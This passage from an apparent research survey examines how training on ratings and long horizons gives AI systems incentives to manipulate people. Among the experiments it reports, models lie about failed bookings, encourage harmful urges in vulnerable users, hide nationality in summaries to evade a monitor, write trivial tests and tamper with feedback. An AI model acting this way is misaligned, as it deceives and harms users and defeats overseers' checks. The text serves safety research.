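2. For each action that the system might take, work out the reward as if the delicate part were in that default condition, while everything else responds to the action normally.
3. Train the system to choose the action with the highest reward calculated in this way.

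If the mixed feed is the default, opinions stay unchanged in the calculation whichever feed the program considers, and the mixed feed gets 5 while the angry feed gets 4. Designers can estimate the default condition by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how opinions normally develop, or by holding opinions at their present value. The estimate must not depend on the action the program is considering, or the incentive comes back.

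Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. Pushing the person into the river earns nothing in itself, but an ordinary agent does it to clear the path and collect the 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the calculation assumes the person stays on the path, the short way is always blocked in that calculation, so the agent takes the long way.

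The agent still responds to what actually happens. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as often desirable, but it is less attractive in a chatbot. A chatbot trained this way would have no reason to create a false belief to raise its rating, but it could still take advantage of one that a customer already held.

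The method removes the system's reason to change people's opinions but not its ability to do so, so opinions may still shift. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and say their method is safe only where the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter attempts to influence them from many directions.

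An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows what happens without stability. It used a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender received a reward of 1 for each click. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. Many copies of the recommender ran in parallel, and periodically the best copies replaced the worst. The researchers calculated the selection scores as if users' preferences had not responded to the recommender's choices.

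Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less than with ordinary scores, and the recommendations were almost as accurate. Users' loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended, because they had not treated loyalty as delicate. Some drift in preferences occurred even when the program chose articles at random, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations increased the drift by showing users the same topics repeatedly.

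The simulation assumes that exposure creates interest, so it is not evidence about how much real feeds change people. It does show that reducing drift is different from eliminating it, and that a designer who measures only drift can't tell how much of it the incentive caused. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing if the worry is that a system uses people's opinions as a means to an end, but it doesn't help someone who mainly worries that users will become more extreme.

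To address that worry, Carey suggests an *impact measure*, which penalises moving opinions away from a baseline. But the penalty makes the reward depend on opinions again, so the system has an instrumental control incentive to hold them at the baseline. It might, for example, hide posts that would have given someone a new interest. Carey thinks this could be worthwhile in some cases, such as when a company wants its recommender to protect users from extremist posts written by others. Companies therefore have to choose between a system whose reward doesn't depend on what happens to people's opinions and one that actively manages them.

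### Incentives that systems do not act on

A diagram can contain a path that the system does not follow. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would tend to learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

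A recommender whose reward depends on accurate predictions has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. A learning method that ignores later consequences may never reveal this incentive. Selecting the best of many copies may reveal it, because a copy that happens to drive those users away will score better. Even then, the recommender may not act on the incentive if others outweigh it. A test that finds no manipulation is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is absent, since a larger model or a longer training run might reveal it.

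Designers can also draw an arrow for an incentive that isn't part of the system's decision problem. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that such an incentive has no effect on behaviour, however anyone describes it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) supports this with tests of leading language models on six tasks. The incentive changed what the models did in the bargaining and committee tasks, where it was part of the task's structure. It made no difference in an inbox-sorting task, as the researchers had predicted in advance. They conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to make a model act on it.

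### Which nodes are the right ones?

Two people can diagram the same system differently and reach different conclusions about its incentives. Carey's example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a program that uses *Q-learning*, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. In one diagram, the program's action affects the future state of the world, which affects the reward, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the future state. In another, the utility is the estimate itself, so the action leads directly to it and the future state is a side effect. But the estimates come from experience of how future states affected rewards, so any harm the program does may be just as closely fitted to its reward even if the diagram shows the future state as a side effect.

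This matters for the redesigned recommender, because replacing clicks with predicted clicks is a similar change. If the predictor learned from people whose opinions had already hardened, the diagram no longer shows the path through opinions, but the predicted clicks still reflect its effects. Better data may not fully solve the problem. Suppose people who read angry posts also pick up new slogans, and people who use those slogans click more. A predictor that holds opinions fixed but uses information about slogans can still favour the angry feed, because the slogans act as a proxy for the opinions it is meant to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system may systematically influence a delicate variable in this way, without having an incentive to influence it, when the variable carries information about the reward.

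Data on outcomes may not be enough to determine which diagram is correct. In another of Carey's examples, a variable W always equals the decision D, and the utility is W + D. Someone who saw only the outcomes could also write the utility as 2D and leave out the arrow from W. The two versions give the same result for every policy, but only the first contains an instrumental control incentive on W. Choosing between them requires knowing what would happen if something other than the decision changed W. For a recommender, that means knowing what users would click on if their opinions changed for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

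Everitt and colleagues answer that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose them. That is true of the reward, which a company can look up in its own code, but much less true of the arrows between a person's mental states. Whether "opinions", "mood" and "knowledge" should be one node or three is partly a question of psychology, and Farquhar and colleagues add that which of them to treat as delicate is an ethical decision.

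### Language models

A language model needs more than one diagram, because imitation, reward and planning enter at different stages, and finding no incentive at one stage doesn't rule one out at another. Pretraining allows no instrumental control incentive on readers' beliefs, because no path in the diagram runs through a reader to the model's error score. Training on people's ratings does allow one on the rater's beliefs, because the rater reads the reply and then supplies the reward. After deployment, whether such a path exists depends on the goal in the model's instructions and on whether the model adopts it.

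Drawing the diagram is also easier than using it to change the training. Carey notes that a path-specific objective requires either the system's own causal model of how it influences people or knowledge of how their preferences would have developed without the system. Most leading AI systems do not use an explicit causal model, and whatever they know about cause and effect is spread across a very large number of weights. He writes that only a few projects have applied these ideas in working systems.

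A conversation contains many decisions, and the incentive at one can depend on the others. Carey compares this to a combination lock that opens at 9-9, where the second digit matters if the first is 9 but not if the first is 8. The criterion can still rule out incentives in such cases if one treats every decision except the one under study as a chance node. *MONA* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning in this way. An ordinary agent has control incentives on the current state and reward and on all later ones. If training scores each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, the agent has no control incentives on later states and rewards, but still has them on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

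## Does planning or learning over a longer horizon favour manipulation?

When designers train a system by reinforcement learning, they choose its *horizon*, which is how far ahead consequences count. If training scores each chatbot reply separately, the horizon is one reply. Training that adds up a month of ratings also gives an early reply credit for its effect on later ratings. A longer horizon favours influence that reduces reward at first but increases it later, though it can discourage influence that reduces later reward.

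### A worked example

Suppose a program chooses what a user sees in an app. Honest content produces 5 points of engagement at every step. The program can instead hook the user, for example with posts that make her anxious about missing something. She dislikes these posts at first, so hooking her produces only 3 points in the first step, but 8 in every step after that.

Over one step, honest content earns 5 and hooking earns 3. Over two steps, honest content earns 5 + 5 = 10 and hooking earns 3 + 8 = 11. Hooking's lead then grows by 3 with every further step.

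Many systems have no fixed last step. Their training usually multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Honest content is then worth 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + …, or 5/(1 − γ), and hooking is worth 3 + 8γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that hooking is worth more when 3(1 − γ) + 8γ > 5, which simplifies to γ > 0.4. A program would therefore hook the user even if a reward one step away counted only half as much as an immediate one.

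The threshold depends on how much hooking costs, how long it takes and how long it lasts.

| Version of the example | Hooking first wins over | Hooking wins if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 steps | 0.4 |
| The user recovers after one step at 8 | 2 steps | 0.67 |
| Hooking takes ten steps at 3 before it works | 17 steps | 0.91 |
| The first step earns 1,000 less than honest content | 335 steps | 0.997 |

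Even a very large initial cost offers no protection if the horizon is long enough and the effect is permanent.

### Recommenders that change their users

Recommenders were traditionally trained for short-term engagement, but by the early 2020s companies including YouTube and Meta were training some of them for long-term engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated what such a program might learn. The program made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned 1 point per click. Its discount factor was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. They assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisan users keener on their own side, as some studies of social media have found.

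The program learned a strategy with three phases. It first tested content to find out which side the user was on. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed mostly posts from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. With centrist users, whom it could not polarise in the simulation, it recommended what they already liked.

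This takes foresight because the program loses clicks at first. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lost 0.3 expected clicks. If, for illustration, one such post raised the 40% to 44%, the program would need to show eight later left-wing posts to gain more clicks than it lost. A program that counted only the next click would never show the right-wing post once it had identified the user's politics.

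Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a short-sighted version, so their simulation does not measure the effect of the horizon. They also found that the program scored about as well as a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy even though the program had little to gain from it.

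*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained to maximise longer-run engagement, using the same simulated users. These users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

The researchers scored the items users picked against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions of both recommenders on the sum of all three scores, which penalises a recommender for moving users' preferences too far. The table gives the average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

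| Items scored by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short, with penalty | Long, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by about a third, but users ended up with items their earlier selves would have valued slightly below zero. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender had the best total of the four, though it lost some engagement. The longer horizon made the recommender better at pursuing whatever the designers scored, including leaving users' preferences alone.

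This is the clearest comparison of horizons among the early simulations, but Carroll and colleagues chose the setting so that a far-sighted program would act on its incentive. The comparison therefore shows that the effect can occur but provides little evidence of how often it does. Like the impact measures that Carey discusses, the penalty can also discourage new interests.

### Effects that last

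How long an effect lasts can matter as much as how far ahead a system looks. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which an agent collects apples and can tamper with its own feedback. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, a base and a marker. At every step, the supervisor places the marker at the correct distance from the base's original position, and the agent then reads the distance between the blocks.

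The supervisor's next update corrects the error if the agent pushes the marker, but if the agent pushes the base two units away from the marker, every later reading is two units too high. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to represent people who give feedback. Pushing the marker is like catching a customer in a good mood just before she rates the service, while pushing the base is like permanently lowering her standards. Lasting changes are a more attractive target for a system that plans ahead, although designers may find them easier to guard against in advance. In the worked example, making the effect permanent instead of brief lowered the threshold from 0.67 to 0.4.

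An agent that learned from the reward readings in the ordinary way went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Another agent chose each action separately, to maximise a supervisor's rating of its long-term usefulness. It mostly gathered apples, but when an apple brought it next to a block that held its feedback, it picked up the block. Looking only one step ahead kept it from seeking out blocks to tamper with, but not from tampering with one already within reach. The two agents also received different kinds of feedback, and their behaviour is described only qualitatively, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

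### Short-sighted training, far-sighted behaviour

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger and two co-authors tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current score by half a point and raises the next step's score by one point, so it is worthwhile only if γ exceeds 0.5, and a program with γ = 0 should always defect. Cooperation is the behaviour to avoid here because it represents giving up reward now to change the situation later.

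Simple learners with γ = 0 almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many copies of a learner and repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of these populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacement, because copies that had cooperated earlier were scoring better by the time of replacement.

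Q-learning can learn to cooperate without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when scores were higher. This made it overestimate the value of cooperating.

The outer loop had a similar effect in the paper's simulated news recommender. Over 20 runs, it made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop increased the drift only when accuracy was above about 60%.

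They also tried *context swapping*, a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner gets the benefit of its investment. This removed most of the cooperation in the game but did not work well in the recommender.

A company can create an outer loop without meaning to. If it trains a recommender on single clicks, tests several versions and keeps the one with the most users after six months, it is selecting for effects over six months, whatever the recommender's discount factor.

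### Influence that pays at once

Making every horizon as short as possible, as the experiments so far might suggest, is not enough. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent's surroundings, by letting a person's reward function change. At each step the person is in some *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and the same action can earn different rewards in different states.

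In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure gives +100. Leaving him alone gives 0. If the system counts his reactions at the time, the total from exposing him at every step is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only over three or more steps.

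Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases like this, with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the best long-run average reward after influencing the person is higher than the best average without influencing them, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. As in the worked example, the loss from influencing the person is fixed, while the gain repeats at every step and eventually outweighs that loss. The theorem covers any influence that changes how the person's evaluations would have developed without the system, so it would apply equally to teaching Bob to enjoy opera.

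Lengthening the horizon also makes new kinds of influence possible, because training that counts rewards only ten steps ahead cannot reinforce a plan that takes twenty steps to work. But a longer horizon can bring later losses into the count too. Suppose clickbait earns a reward of 8 in the first step and 3 in every later step, because users lose trust in the site, while honest content earns 5 in every step. Clickbait has the higher total over one step (8 to 5) and over two (11 to 10), but the lower total over three (14 to 15). Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, clickbait has the higher total only if γ is below 0.6. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

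If a person scores an action after it has influenced her, that influence can also raise the score within a single step. For example, the booking assistant's remark about New York's weather steered the customer and shaped the rating that followed, all in one reply, so a shorter horizon would not have removed the incentive. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that the best choice depends on the application.

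So a designer also needs to know when, if ever, a particular kind of influence starts to lower the system's score. If users who feel deceived leave within a week, a longer horizon may protect them, but if they never find out, a longer horizon gives the system more time to gain from deceiving them.

### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

Useful work often takes many steps, so a purely short-sighted system may be safe but not much use. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar tries to solve this problem by rewarding each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's prediction of how much it will help later. The system can learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. The team compared this one-step training with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and in each setting both methods used the same rewards.

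The setting closest to manipulation involved loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers generated synthetic data in which the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in every case. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

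With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, more doubtfully than Welsh applicants with identical finances. The monitor rarely detected this. With one-step training, the model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

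A slanted summary that steers a decision without saying anything false looks a lot like manipulation, although here the reader was the model itself, not a person. Early in ordinary training, the slant also worked on a separate copy of the model that had not learned the code, so its effect did not at first depend on a private signal. One-step training stopped preventing the hidden use of nationality when the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with the result of a decision that such a copy actually made, because the model then had an immediate incentive to write summaries that swayed the copy.

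In a programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged would pass. With one-step training, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had not seen.

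The third setting varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps. An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera with a box and then score twice. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. They also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's predictions were inaccurate, so the shortest horizon was not always the most useful. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the team's released data that ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases, while one-step training led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

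Those figures assume an ideal overseer. When Heath trained a model to act as the overseer, the agent still never blocked the camera under the best version, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. The agent may have needed more training, since this small pilot ran for about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original.

One-step training lowers performance even with a good overseer, because it gives up strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* does not recommend the method for current systems. The method also does not prevent manipulation that takes only a single action, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the reply.

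Behaviour doesn't change smoothly with the horizon either. The paper gives a small decision problem where looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91. In an auction experiment left out of the main results, two agents could have agreed to take turns winning at tiny prices. Ordinary training over several auctions gave them a reason to do this, and they tried it, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did with one-step training. The researchers suspect problems with the learning set-up.

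### Conversations with language models

Developers increasingly train language models on whole conversations, so the choice of horizon is a practical question. A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains the same language model over different horizons and measures how much it manipulates people, and the closest studies measure something else.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on conversations with simulated users. In both cases, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then fell. The models also learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. Training on conversations therefore did not prevent the model from gaming its score, but these tricks are not evidence of manipulation.

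*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that such gaming may get worse over longer horizons, because a model can spread it over several steps, but leaves the question to future work. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does measure deception, and trains models over whole conversations to reduce it. The training rewards success at a task and subtracts a penalty for deceiving the listener. As with the penalised recommender, a longer horizon may help if the score penalises the harm.

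The training horizon also doesn't limit how far ahead a model can plan once people use it. For example, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text can still write coherent paragraphs. *MONA* warns that a model may pursue long-term strategies because of a character its developers gave it, even if reinforcement learning did not reward those strategies.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one model with the same simulated customers, one on the rating of each reply and the other on the total rating for the conversation, and then compare how they treat people. Judging by the arithmetic, both could learn to flatter, but the copy trained on totals would be more likely to learn slower methods, such as making a customer dependent on the chatbot.

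## What happens when people's reactions supply the reward?

When people's ratings supply the reward, a system can raise its score by doing the task better or by influencing the raters. *Feedback gaming* means getting good ratings through such influence instead of good work. A familiar form is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A thumbs-up for flattery earns the same reward as a thumbs-up for good advice, so training makes both kinds of reply more frequent.

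Even sensible raters can reward manipulative replies. The customer with the failed booking could not see the error, but people also overlook influence that happens in plain view. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants readily noticed simulated authority and intrusive questions, but they often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour. A smaller group recognised a tactic and accepted it anyway, for example because they found it comforting. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, but either could lead people to rate a manipulative reply highly.

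### Four kinds of conversation

The booking assistant comes from a larger experiment, in which Williams and colleagues trained models on four kinds of conversation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated the following steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, whose part another language model plays.
2. The simulated users rate the conversations, and the researchers label the best ones thumbs-up and the worst ones thumbs-down.
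3. A method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
4. The updated model returns to the first step, until the ratings stop rising.

The method needs only a verdict on each conversation, not a comparison between two replies, so it suits users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

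| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a "therapist" about an urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants a booking, and the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To lie about the booking, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | The user trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
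| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all these conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the method finds better-rated replies only by random sampling, and safety training had often discouraged the best-rated ones. The model probably reached them in small steps, because a slightly more indulgent reply got a slightly better rating and the next round started from there. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way, so the result is not specific to Llama.

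In the advice conversations, the model got higher ratings by changing what users did. A simulated user who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. This is the experiment's clearest case of a model steering someone's actions to improve a later rating, though Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

### Two users in a hundred

In the runs described so far, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, the researchers also tried mixing two kinds of users. Some had backgrounds implying they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and they rewarded encouragement of harmful urges. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

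Even a small minority of users can make it rewarding for a model to treat users differently. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users reward honest advice and 2 reward encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 good ratings, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100 by encouraging those 2 users and being honest with the rest.

The model targeted gullible users even when their backgrounds did not explicitly label them as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from other users. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users would have more such clues.

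Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. The tests use general prompts, which probably lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Reading the model's replies to the kinds of users in its training data is a more reliable check, but outside testers usually don't have those conversations.

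### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

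The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model being trained from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of the trip instead, which the judge was less likely to catch.

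In the therapy and political conversations, the judge was good at spotting harmful replies and removed a large share of the data. The model still learned to produce harmful replies, even though the only examples left were borderline ones that the judge had passed. It apparently learned the tendency in those examples and exaggerated it.

Both remedies left the source of the reward unchanged. Customers still could not see the error, and vulnerable users still gave high ratings to encouragement.

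The researchers also let one of the therapy models reason privately before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often proposed deceiving the user for that purpose. Explicitly harmful motives were rare. The reasoning could be planning or an after-the-fact justification for a reply that training had already made likely. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

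### Would real people reward this?

One objection is that the researchers designed the users. A model will learn to encourage drug use if simulated users rate that highly, but this doesn't show what real users want. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users giving such ratings is enough for a model to learn the behaviour, and that real people have many reasons to give misleading ratings. People like to hear that they are right, and they often rate a reply before they see its consequences. They may not know what the chatbot did on their behalf, and a few may want to teach it bad behaviour.

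The reply works for the booking task, where the problem affects every customer because it comes from what customers can't see. For the therapy task, the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how many people give them. The researchers did not test with real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining the models would have been very expensive and, in some of these settings, possibly unethical.

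They point instead to a study with real raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). It found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince evaluators that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk.

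That argument holds for targeting, but users also have a stake in the answer that annotators lack. Someone who runs broken code finds out that it is broken and may change the rating. Users are therefore probably easier to mislead than annotators about things they never get to check, but harder to mislead about things they soon do. Misleading someone about a coding answer is also very different from encouraging an addiction.

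### Thumbs and hearts in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The incident shows that the problem can reach a very widely used product, but because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear from this case how much the ratings contributed.

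In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) isolated the effect of users' reactions more cleanly. They trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji from users, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. The reward also included helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

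| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye without having the conversation first. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. This is crude feedback gaming, but a poor example of manipulation, because it exploits a coincidence in the data and does not depend on changing anyone's mind.

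The change in tone is more relevant, as the chatbot became more cheerful and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Training the chatbot on these scores therefore rewarded warmth but did little to reward accuracy. Han and colleagues relied on the separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to correct this, but they did not test whether the chatbot had become more deceptive.

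Their figures also help answer the objection about simulated users. People gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, but the training set still contained 100,000 messages with hearts. If 2% of those came from people who reward harmful encouragement, that would be about 2,000 examples. The predictor also saw up to ten exchanges of earlier conversation, so it could in principle learn to recognise such people, though nobody has shown that it did.

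Another team at Meta decided against using such signals as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and connected this with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. People also tend to give the thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer rather than to its clarifying questions, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over useful questions. Such a model can also credit a reply for the good mood that earlier replies created.

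The main reward therefore came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used these predictions only to help choose examples for the model to imitate. This is a weaker use of the signal, but it still favours replies that please people or keep them talking.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The exception was version 12, for which engagement fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters at all. A reward model trained on users' conversations had rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but a similar model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had also started using emojis heavily. The team now treats a score above 65% as a warning that the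 chatbot is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This check guards against a chatbot that scores well but fails to engage users, but not against one that keeps users talking by manipulating them, because engagement would rise. Nie and colleagues did not measure manipulation.

### Competing for an audience

Businesses and politicians also care whether their message beats a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between two messages, and the models learned to write more like the winning message. The prompts told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared each message with the product description, candidate's biography or news article it was based on.

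The table covers the training version in which the models also learned to predict the panel's comments. "Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
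| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report more dramatic headline figures: a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the social media figures come from a single training run. The sales figures combine results from two ways of training Llama, and the election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The harm percentages are also relative increases from low starting rates. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, for instance, was from 2.3% to 2.6% of messages.

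The direction is still fairly consistent. El and Zou also measured other kinds of harm, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. When results from both training methods are averaged for each model and measure, harm rose in nine cases out of ten. The panel saw only the messages, so an invented detail was not penalised, much like the hidden error in the booking task.

It is less clear that the falsehoods won the contests. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, which might help to sell it. Another changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80, which is more likely carelessness. Llama won more often on social media while its disinformation fell, so engagement can rise without more falsehood.

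El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real people as well as to simulated customers. But misleading pitches had become only slightly more common in that condition, so they can't explain much of the preference.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

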